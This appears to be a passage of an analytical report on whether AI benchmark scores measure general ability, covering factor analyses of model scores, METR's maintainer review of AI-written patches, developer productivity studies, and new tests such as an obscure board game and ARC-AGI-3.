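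C, D and α are all unknown, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link the benchmarks they took.

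The units are arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every C and D, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI rescales the results for the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The single number predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models. It also accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, while GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accounts for 75% on its own. The METR result is better evidence of generality than the fit to the benchmarks, because those benchmarks were used to calculate the number. But most of METR's tasks are also scored automatically.

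Ho and colleagues assume a single ability for simplicity and acknowledge that the assumption is false. Their prediction errors form a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

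### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) can check how much of the variation one number captures without assuming an answer. It usually works as follows:

1. The analyst makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescales the columns so that they all have the same average and spread.
2. A program looks for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. This sum is the first component.
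3. The program then looks for the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has accounted for all the variation.
4. The analyst compares how much of the total variance each component covers.

If every pair among k benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first principal component accounts for [1 + (k − 1)r]/k of the variance in standardized scores. For ten benchmarks with correlations of 0.7, that is 73%. If the correlations were 0, no component would account for more than 10%.

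In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, late 2025), Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, and the twelve largest ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. A model's value on this component is therefore roughly an average of its benchmark scores.

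Random data also produce some components larger than others, so Burnham compared his components with those from random tables of the same shape, a check called parallel analysis. The first component was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

The second component has positive weights for tests in which a model operates software over many steps, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weights for two vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham named it "Claudiness".

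Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Burnham filled each gap using scores from the five most similar models. This may strengthen the first component, because it assumes that models with similar results on some benchmarks have similar results on others.

### One ability or many improved together

Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and work on one doesn't improve the others. Developers work on each of them because customers want models that can do many things.

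The transfer ratio, meaning the points gained on another test for each point gained on the first, would be about 1 if a single general ability drove all the scores and points on different tests were comparable. It would be 0 if each score depended on separate work. But tables of scores look much the same in both cases. A new model from a well-funded company will beat an old one at mathematics, coding and science, whether one improvement raised all three scores or three teams raised one each.

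AI systems have varied in how general their abilities are. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Later, language models trained only to predict the next word overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

Burnham sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, but accepts that such training might still generalise very well. He also suggests checking whether results on an unusual, uncontaminated test follow the first component.

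*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts a similar argument that psychologists have had about people for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general intelligence, *g*, to explain it. The first component of scores on such tests typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance. Krakauer distinguishes this statistical pattern, "psychometric g", from "psychological g", a single capacity supposed to cause it. Godfrey Thomson accepted the pattern but did not think a single capacity caused it. He argued that each test draws on many small processes, and that scores correlate because different tests share some of them.

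Thomson's account suggests a third possibility for language models, in which some pairs of skills share many processes and others share few, but all the scores still correlate. This fits the training experiments better than either of Burnham's extremes, because practice in mathematics helped programming much more than it helped law.

### Two tests with a shared trend

An invented example shows how much of the correlation between scores on two tests can come from progress over time. A company releases four models, one a year, and gives each model both tests. Scores on both tests rise by an average of 20 points a year, so the tests have the same trend line.

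| Model | Test A | Test B | Trend | A minus trend | B minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22 | 19 | 20 | +2 | −1 |
| Second | 38 | 43 | 40 | −2 | +3 |
| Third | 58 | 57 | 60 | −2 | −3 |
| Fourth | 82 | 81 | 80 | +2 | +1 |

The correlation between the scores on A and B is 0.99, and the first component covers 99.5% of the variance. Subtracting the trend from the scores leaves each model with one remainder per test. Multiplying each model's two remainders and adding the products gives −2 − 6 + 6 + 2 = 0, so the correlation between the remainders is 0. A model that scores above the trend on A therefore does not tend to score above it on B.

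Either of Burnham's worlds would produce the correlation of 0.99, since the trend could come from one ability or from two teams that each added about 20 points a year. Four models are far too few for the correlation of 0 between the remainders to show that there were two teams. If the second model had scored 37 on test B instead of 43, that correlation would also have been 0.99. If the remainders were pure chance and followed a bell curve, four models would give a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 half the time.

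A convincing test would need dozens of models, released by different companies within a few months of each other and run on the same benchmarks with similar harnesses and computing budgets. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations depend on the range of models on each benchmark. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

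Even good data of this kind could be misleading, because a company with more money and better researchers may beat the trend in both mathematics and coding by working harder on both. The remainders would then be correlated even if there were no transfer between the skills.

### Removing the trend from real scores

Krakauer did the same calculation with 19 real models and five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond. The first component covered 90% of the variance. A straight line fitted to each benchmark's scores over time accounted for 47% to 72% of their variation. After he subtracted those lines, the first component still covered 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive, averaging 0.71.

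This is good evidence that the general component is not just a by-product of progress over time. If only the trend had linked the five benchmarks, the first component's share would have fallen to around 20%, or somewhat more in so small a sample. Models that were good for their date in one subject were usually also good in the others. Larger size, better data, a bigger budget or real transfer between subjects could produce that result.

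Krakauer also thinks the general component has weakened. It explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those from the following six months. He attributes the drop to developers taking different approaches and specialising. But each figure is based on only seven models, so the drop may be partly due to chance. In a later group of only four models, tested on four benchmarks, the share was 64%.

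He also finds signs of trade-offs between skills, but this evidence is much weaker than it looks. When he removed the first component from the scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The first component is close to a plain average of the five scores, and once that average is removed, a model that is above it on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, that alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25, even if no skill comes at the expense of any other.

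MATH and GPQA Diamond stayed positively correlated (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53). This may reflect a difference between hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work, but parallel analysis did not confirm a second component in any of Krakauer's data sets.

### Model size and the number of abilities

Principal component analysis (PCA) tries to explain all the variation in scores, including the quirks of individual tests. A latent factor model instead assumes that each score is a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to that test. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied both methods to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark.

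In a standard factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the hidden abilities explained. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected the number of parameters in each AI model. He added AI model size to the factor model as an influence on the abilities and replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped one. Three factors then replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was a stand-in for size.

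His own results suggest a different explanation. With the S-shaped curve but without size, the three shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, so changing the curve produced nearly all of the split. The factors could also correlate with each other, and all three rose with model size, so a general ability might still underlie them. Kearns's new model predicted scores on questions he had left out with a lower average error than PCA, but the difference was not statistically significant.

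The average rank correlation between the 19 groups of questions was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score that a model's size would predict, so size accounts for part of the agreement, but a moderate amount remains.

Making a model larger is a single change that raises scores on many different tasks, so size is not really an alternative to general ability. But if larger models are better at everything because pre-training taught them more, scores will show a strong general factor even if later training against verifiers brings only narrow gains. The factor therefore cannot show which kind of training produced a particular rise in scores.

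Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using answers from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They preferred a "bifactor" structure, in which each answer depends on a general ability and an ability specific to that benchmark. It reproduced the correlations between questions better than either a single ability or six unrelated abilities. However, six unrelated abilities predicted answers the researchers had held back about as well as the bifactor structure did, and both predicted them better than a single ability.

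Many of the 4,000 entries were modified copies or mixtures of a few original models, so they provide much less evidence than 4,000 independent models would. This is probably also true of Kearns's sample, which comes from the same public leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues also found that increasing model size helps more on some benchmarks than on others, and that progress on one benchmark can coincide with worse performance on another.

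The number of abilities needed to explain benchmark scores also depends on who takes the tests. Average people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles but little better than chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can fit both. In 2026, researchers extended the ECI's method to include groups of people and used four abilities: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks with software, and older kinds of question answering. This version predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did.

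The four abilities are less certain than their names suggest. Only 6% of the table of scores was filled, and the calculation produced a single set of abilities only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. But the basic conflict between people's scores and models' scores does not depend on these assumptions. One dimension may describe current language models well because companies build them in similar ways, rather than because the tasks require one ability.

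The choice of tests matters as much. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across ten popular benchmarks and 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) used a different collection of tests and found that the first component explained almost 70%, with up to three components larger than chance would produce. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, where one factor explained only 47% and a good fit needed three. Models that refuse more requests do worse on one of the eight benchmarks and better on the others in its group, so its scores run opposite to theirs. Safety tests are a poor test of general ability because they partly measure how willing a model is to answer, but these results show that analysing a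 table of model scores does not always produce a dominant factor.

### Tasks that no benchmark includes

These methods all start from a table of scores, so tasks missing from the table can't affect the result. Suppose ten checkable benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.8. The first component then accounts for 82% of their variance. That figure would still be 82% if there were ten other kinds of work, such as managing people, on which performance was entirely unrelated to the benchmark scores but had never been measured.

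Adding a single benchmark for one of the missing kinds of work would barely change this. The first component would still cover 75% of the variance across the 11 tests. The new benchmark would form a separate component with 9%, which parallel analysis would probably classify as noise. The analysis would show two equal components of 41% each only if all ten missing kinds of work had benchmarks, and those benchmarks also had correlations of 0.8 with each other. So some of the smaller components that look like noise in Burnham's analysis may be real abilities that few benchmarks test.

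Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence on the index, although the questions would be the same. They also say that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI requires scores between 0 and 1, which excludes some tests that rely on human judgement instead of a verifier. One is WebDev Arena, where people compare two models' work and the result is a rating like those in chess.

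These analyses include a few tests of work that no program can score. In the four-ability version of the index, the Remote Labor Index, where people judge finished freelance projects, helps define the same ability as SWE-Bench Pro, where automatic tests judge code. Models that do well on one therefore tend to do well on the other. This is limited direct evidence that models that are better at work a program can score also tend to be better at work it can't, but there are too few scores and too many added assumptions to show how strong the relationship is.

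## Passing an automatic check and producing usable work

For many tasks, a program can check only some of the requirements. Tests can show whether a bug fix works, but not whether the new code is easy to read or follows the project's conventions. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, care about all of these because they will have to work with the code for years. Coding therefore allows an unusually direct comparison between automatic checks and human judgment, since both can be applied to the same piece of work and differences in subject or difficulty don't affect the result.

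### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that pass

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none could go into the projects unchanged. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation.

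For a larger study published in March 2026, METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues (reported bugs or requests) in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and one each from the programming tools Sphinx and pytest. By METR's counts, 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and used the other 31 patches, which covered 27 issues, to check this. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those 27 issues. The true share of issues where the tests reject valid patches may be higher, since OpenAI's audit found many over-strict tests in the benchmark.

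METR did not tell the maintainers where each patch came from. They reviewed the code on GitHub much as they normally would, except that they could not run the project's automatic checks and METR asked them to ignore missing tests. Ignoring missing tests favoured the models, which had not been instructed to write proper ones.

Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. This time they accepted only about 68%. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%. The human patches all pass the tests, so the test scores need no adjustment.

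After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points higher on the tests than with maintainers (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, then, nearly half of the patches that passed were not good enough.

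METR's error estimates don't include the uncertainty in the baseline. The 68% acceptance rate for human patches is based on only 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points. If the true rate were 55%, the gap would shrink to about 16 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would grow to about 30. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human patches, which would make the models look worse. But a gap appeared in all three projects, from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest, so the test scores almost certainly overstated how many patches were ready to use.

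The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not properly fix the problem or broke other code, and the tests had missed these faults. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards, which the tests were never meant to detect. The mix of reasons differed between models. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was much worse, so a model's test score is a poor guide to qualities the tests don't measure.

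### Whether the gains are overstated too

A lower score from maintainers does not by itself show that benchmark gains are overstated. Suppose a model's test score rises from 40% to 80%. If maintainers accept half of the passing patches both times, the share of usable patches rises from 20% to 40%, a gain of 20 points instead of 40. But if they accept half at first and three-quarters later, the usable share rises from 20% to 60%. Both measures then gain 40 points, even though the test score is 20 points too high each time.

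METR fitted a straight line to each set of scores against the models' release dates. The adjusted maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The 95% confidence interval, about −1 to 20, barely includes zero. When METR counted only models that led the field at release, which removed GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. That interval runs from about −20 to 28, so maintainer scores could be rising much more slowly than test scores or much faster.

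The result also differs between projects. Maintainers' scores rose more slowly than test scores in Sphinx (by 21.4 points a year) and pytest (by 23.7), but faster in scikit-learn (by 12.1). The standard errors do not account for the choice of models, and with only five models, a different choice could change the result. METR calls the difference in rates only suggestive.

Even if the difference of 9.6 points a year is real, usable patches may have increased in the same proportion as passing ones. METR's counts imply that test scores rose by roughly 28 points a year. If maintainers had accepted the same share of passing patches from every model, about 58% after adjustment, maintainers' scores would have risen about 12 points a year more slowly than test scores. The observed difference is slightly smaller, so the data fit a constant acceptance rate. With a constant rate, the benchmark would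 still overstate the gain in points, as in the example where both scores double.

METR also converted the results into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
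| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

From the oldest model to the newest, the horizon grew about twelvefold when measured by the tests and fourfold when measured by the maintainers' decisions. METR warns against treating this gap as strong evidence that the gain was overstated. SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length to estimate a horizon precisely, and the confidence interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to 2. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog reply to METR's study, disputes even the gentle upward slope that METR drew through the merge rates. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, the horizons based on maintainers' decisions are 6, 4, 2 and 8 minutes, which could fit several trends.

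Test scores can overstate or understate the improvement between successive Claude models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but this overstated the gain. Maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many of the extra patches that passed the tests failed on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more issues than Opus 4, which probably understated the gain, because most of its improvement was in code quality, which the tests do not measure.

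Each model in METR's study had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the patch. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults, and it does not claim that the models face a fundamental limit. Its earlier study, from 2025, raised the possibility that models were improving at documentation and code quality about as fast as at making code work, but from a lower starting point. Epoch AI found that progress on several benchmarks sped up around 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Neither organisation had the data to settle whether models are improving as fast at work that is harder to check.

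### Tests with later models

The newest model in METR's blind review, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the review with later models. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and listed what a patch would need for them to accept it. Tests check some of these criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability. One check takes the tests written by the model being evaluated and runs them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A patch that misses any essential criterion scores zero.

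Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. One task was to add a function to handle every warning message in a program. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output was the same, but if a programmer later changed where the function sends its messages, the first line of each of these warnings would go to a different place from the rest. The patch would pass ordinary tests, but a maintainer might well reject it.

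These results show that later models still produced many patches that fell short of maintainers' standards, but they don't show how fast models are improving. Cognition chose difficult tasks and did not publish a comparison with test-only scores on the same tasks. It also has a commercial interest in a benchmark that separates coding tools by quality, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard. FrontierCode shows how maintainers' judgement can be built into an automatic check. Developers could then train models to pass that check, so the gap that METR found might close for the qualities it covers but remain for others that nobody has written down.

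Maintainers' approval is also an imperfect check. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' changes intended to speed up software. Of 30 changes that maintainers had accepted, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made the software slower. Of 28 accepted changes with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code, so those tests could not show that the change worked. Reviewers can catch problems visible in the code, but confirming that software runs faster requires measuring its speed.

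### From usable patches to productivity

A patch can be acceptable without helping anyone much. A model's usefulness depends on its capability, but also on its cost, the time people spend instructing it and checking its work, and what happens to the work afterwards.

In a 2025 study, METR's researchers found that none of the patches they read was ready to use. They estimated that a person could fix one in 42 minutes on average, compared with 1.3 hours for the original work, which would mean that a model with no acceptable patches could still save almost half the time. But the estimate was rough and left out the time people spend giving instructions, waiting and deciding whether a patch is worth repairing. The tasks also came from METR's randomised trial of experienced open-source developers, in which AI tools made tasks take 19% longer in early 2025.

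METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025. Developers again submitted tasks, and chance decided whether they could use AI on each one. This table gives the change in completion time with AI:

| Developers | Change in time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

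The shift from a slowdown towards a speedup is what we would expect if benchmark gains were useful in practice, but METR considers the new data very weak evidence of the speedup's size. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks for the same reason, so the trial probably missed the work on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than these estimates.

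Company records avoid the problem of people declining to work without AI, but they lack a trial's random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes accepted into its software. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the paper estimates the gain from AI at 1.46 times. The paper describes this as an upper bound on what other firms should expect, because the company had generous AI budgets and many new projects.

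The pull requests did not get smaller, which suggests that developers were not simply splitting up their work to meet the target. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the study cannot show whether better models caused the increase, because developers were also using AI more heavily and gaining experience with it as new models arrived. When He and colleagues tested for the effect of an invented model release in August 2025, the effect appeared as large as those of the real releases.

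The review of finished work also changed. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews with written comments fell from 39% to 21%. The share of pull requests that the company accepted fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change did not rise. These figures give no sign of a sudden collapse in quality, but they could miss defects that take longer to surface. Merged pull requests also passed a different check in 2026 than in 2024, so the count does not reflect the same standard throughout.

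### Why bottlenecks hide changes in ability

Review is only one of the steps between writing code and delivering a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who had adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Using every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, was associated with 180% more commits (recorded changes to code), but only 50% more projects and 30% more releases (packaged versions that users can install).

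It would be a mistake to divide 30 by 180 and treat the result as a transfer ratio. Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other, and they estimate it at 0.25, which is low. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows the effect:

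output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³]^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Code, human effort and output all start at 1. If AI multiplies the amount of code by 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even with unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%. A large improvement in a model's ability to write code could therefore leave the number of releases almost unchanged. The equal weights are invented for this example, and the full model has several stages.

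The bottlenecks may partly reflect narrow ability, because a generally capable model would also review the code and decide what to release. But companies may also keep people in those jobs because of habit, liability or caution, even if a model could do them well. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes disagreement over whether people should review AI-written code at all. The company StrongDM forbids its agents from sending code to human reviewers, while other developers insist that a person approve every change. The same model would produce different amounts of finished software under these policies. Adding an AI reviewer may not remove the bottleneck, since developers in the study's survey who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up.

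Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, although the increase varied and one marketplace showed little change. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased on any of the four. The extra apps might be poor, or people might not have found them yet, and the data don't show which.

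## What unfamiliar tests show about general ability

Developers train models to fix bugs and do office work, so progress on those tasks cannot show how far ability extends beyond their training. If gains on public benchmarks come from a general improvement, a new model's scores on tests that nobody prepared it for should rise roughly in line with its overall score. If the gains come from practice on many separate kinds of task, scores on unfamiliar tests should lag behind. Burnham suggested a check like this to help distinguish between his "deep" and "contingent" explanations.

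A test is unfamiliar to a model if neither its tasks nor close imitations of them appeared in training. Keeping the questions secret keeps the tasks themselves out of training, but not the imitations. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its third benchmark, explains how a developer could prepare a model for questions the developer has never seen. A model generates new tasks in the same format as the public examples, solves them and checks the solutions automatically. The developer then trains it on the reasoning that led to correct solutions and repeats the process, possibly for millions of tasks, so that the secret questions are similar to ones the model has already practiced.

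The foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not the developers intended it. Those benchmarks represent coloured grids as arrays of numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. These are the benchmark's colour codes, but the prompt gave neither the codes nor the benchmark's name. The model's training data almost certainly included a lot of ARC material, though that material could have come from the web.

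Outsiders can rarely check whether a test is unfamiliar to a model, because companies keep their training data private. Test makers can choose obscure material and look for signs that the model was trained on it, but they are still guessing.

### A little-known board game

*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test Epoch AI built around Earthborne Rangers, a board game played mostly with cards, in which a player explores a wilderness and completes missions. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, needs little spatial reasoning, and rewards both long-term strategy and good play from turn to turn. A person takes two to four hours to play through the opening section once.

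In the standard version of this test, EBR-bench, a model plays the opening section ten times. It has the rulebook, a map and a tool for looking up cards, and it can keep notes between playthroughs. Each playthrough offers 21 objectives, which the model has to discover for itself. The model's score is the better of its last two playthroughs.

At launch in July 2026, models showed almost no sign of learning, even over 30 playthroughs. They were especially bad at managing fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds, while random play loses 3.5 and gets about five. The models also tried few of the possible decks, although the choice of deck can double the highest achievable score.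 With a guide written by an experienced player, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so failing to work out good strategies was only part of the models' problem. Epoch AI concluded that models "remain fairly limited by their training distributions".

Epoch AI then recruited 15 people, two of whom dropped out early. They played through a text interface much like the models' and could spend up to 60 hours on the game. The best player completed all 21 objectives. Participants earned a bonus for scoring 10 or more, which Epoch AI labelled "better than AI". They came from the test makers' personal and professional networks, and some already knew the game, so their median score does not represent the general public's.

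Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, frontier models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best human. Part of the rise since July comes from a change in scoring, from the average of a model's final playthroughs to the better of two, which gives a higher score for the same play. Other settings also affect scores. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or almost three objectives, when the software condensed its conversation history earlier.

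These changes affect Epoch AI's learning score less, because it compares a model with itself. It is the model's score after ten playthroughs minus its score in a separate run of two. In July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three. These models could improve at an obscure game by playing it and taking notes, which their predecessors could not. Developers may have trained them to keep better notes, since this also helps with long office tasks. If so, the skill transferred to a board game.

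General ability seems only loosely related to skill at this game. Epoch AI plots each model's score against the score predicted by its Capabilities Index (ECI). At launch, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, as expected from their ECI scores, but GPT-5.2 was plausibly about as good at the game as GPT-5.5. The estimates were noisy, and all these models played so far below expert level that large differences in general ability could produce only small differences in score.

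### The banned card

According to Epoch AI, Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one card that let it avoid much of the work of managing fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without taking full advantage of it. The best human player had also used it. Epoch AI banned the card in September, and the score it now publishes for Astra comes from the game without it.

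Epoch AI wanted to measure how well models learn the whole game, not whether they find "one weird trick". With the card in play, a perfect score is weak evidence of the other skills. But finding the best strategy in an unfamiliar game is also evidence of the ability the test was meant to detect. Epoch AI removed that strategy after seeing which model had found it, so scores under the new rule leave out a real difference between Astra and its predecessors.

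This change weakens the test as evidence because the rules now depend partly on the results. The damage is limited, since Epoch AI checked several other leading models and found that banning the card made no significant difference to their scores. But the people who played in July and August could still use the card, so the published comparison with them puts Astra at a disadvantage. Epoch AI plans to keep testing new models with the card as well, but won't put those results on the leaderboard.

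### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number a typical person took on a first attempt, so a model that wins only after much trial and error gets less credit. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public to set that baseline.

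The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, and tried to avoid resemblance to existing games. They also checked the games against one another, and judged two too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This check prevents practice on one game from revealing how to solve another, but it can't rule out that a developer has built similar games for training.

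Scores stayed near zero at first. R&D World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led at launch with 0.50%. The newer Opus 4.7 did worse, with 0.18%, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Then they rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
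| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Astra's 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Its 99.9% comes from a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Across the six reasoning-effort settings ARC Prize tested, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the other. With the second harness, Astra at its highest effort used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. That result is the better guide to what Astra can do with its developer's own memory tools, but the standard result is the one to compare with earlier models.

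By one rough calculation, even the standard scores rose much faster than general ability. In the equation behind the ECI, a score's log-odds, ln[score/(1 − score)], equal the slope times the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. Going from 0.5% to 62.7% raises the log-odds by 5.8. Capability rose by 0.88 in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5. At that rate, it would have risen by about 0.41 in the seven months between Opus 4.6 and Astra. The slope would have to be about 14 for a gain of that size to explain the higher score. With a slope of 3, that gain would have raised the score only from 0.5% to 1.7%.

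The calculation treats the ARC score as a simple share of correct answers, which it isn't. The test may also be unusually sensitive to ability. Later levels build on ideas from earlier ones, so a model that misses an early idea may lose several levels at once. ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Both patterns would make scores jump when models become slightly better at working out rules. Alternatively, developers may have prepared for this kind of test.

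### Preparation or general ability

Developers had time to prepare. Months before Astra's release, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described the coming benchmark's interactive format and the skills it would require. The Decoder reported that the foundation released 25 of the games to the public in March. In a February post quoted by a Hacker News commenter, foundation co-founder François Chollet predicted that scores would rise fast if large laboratories targeted the new benchmark as they had the previous one.

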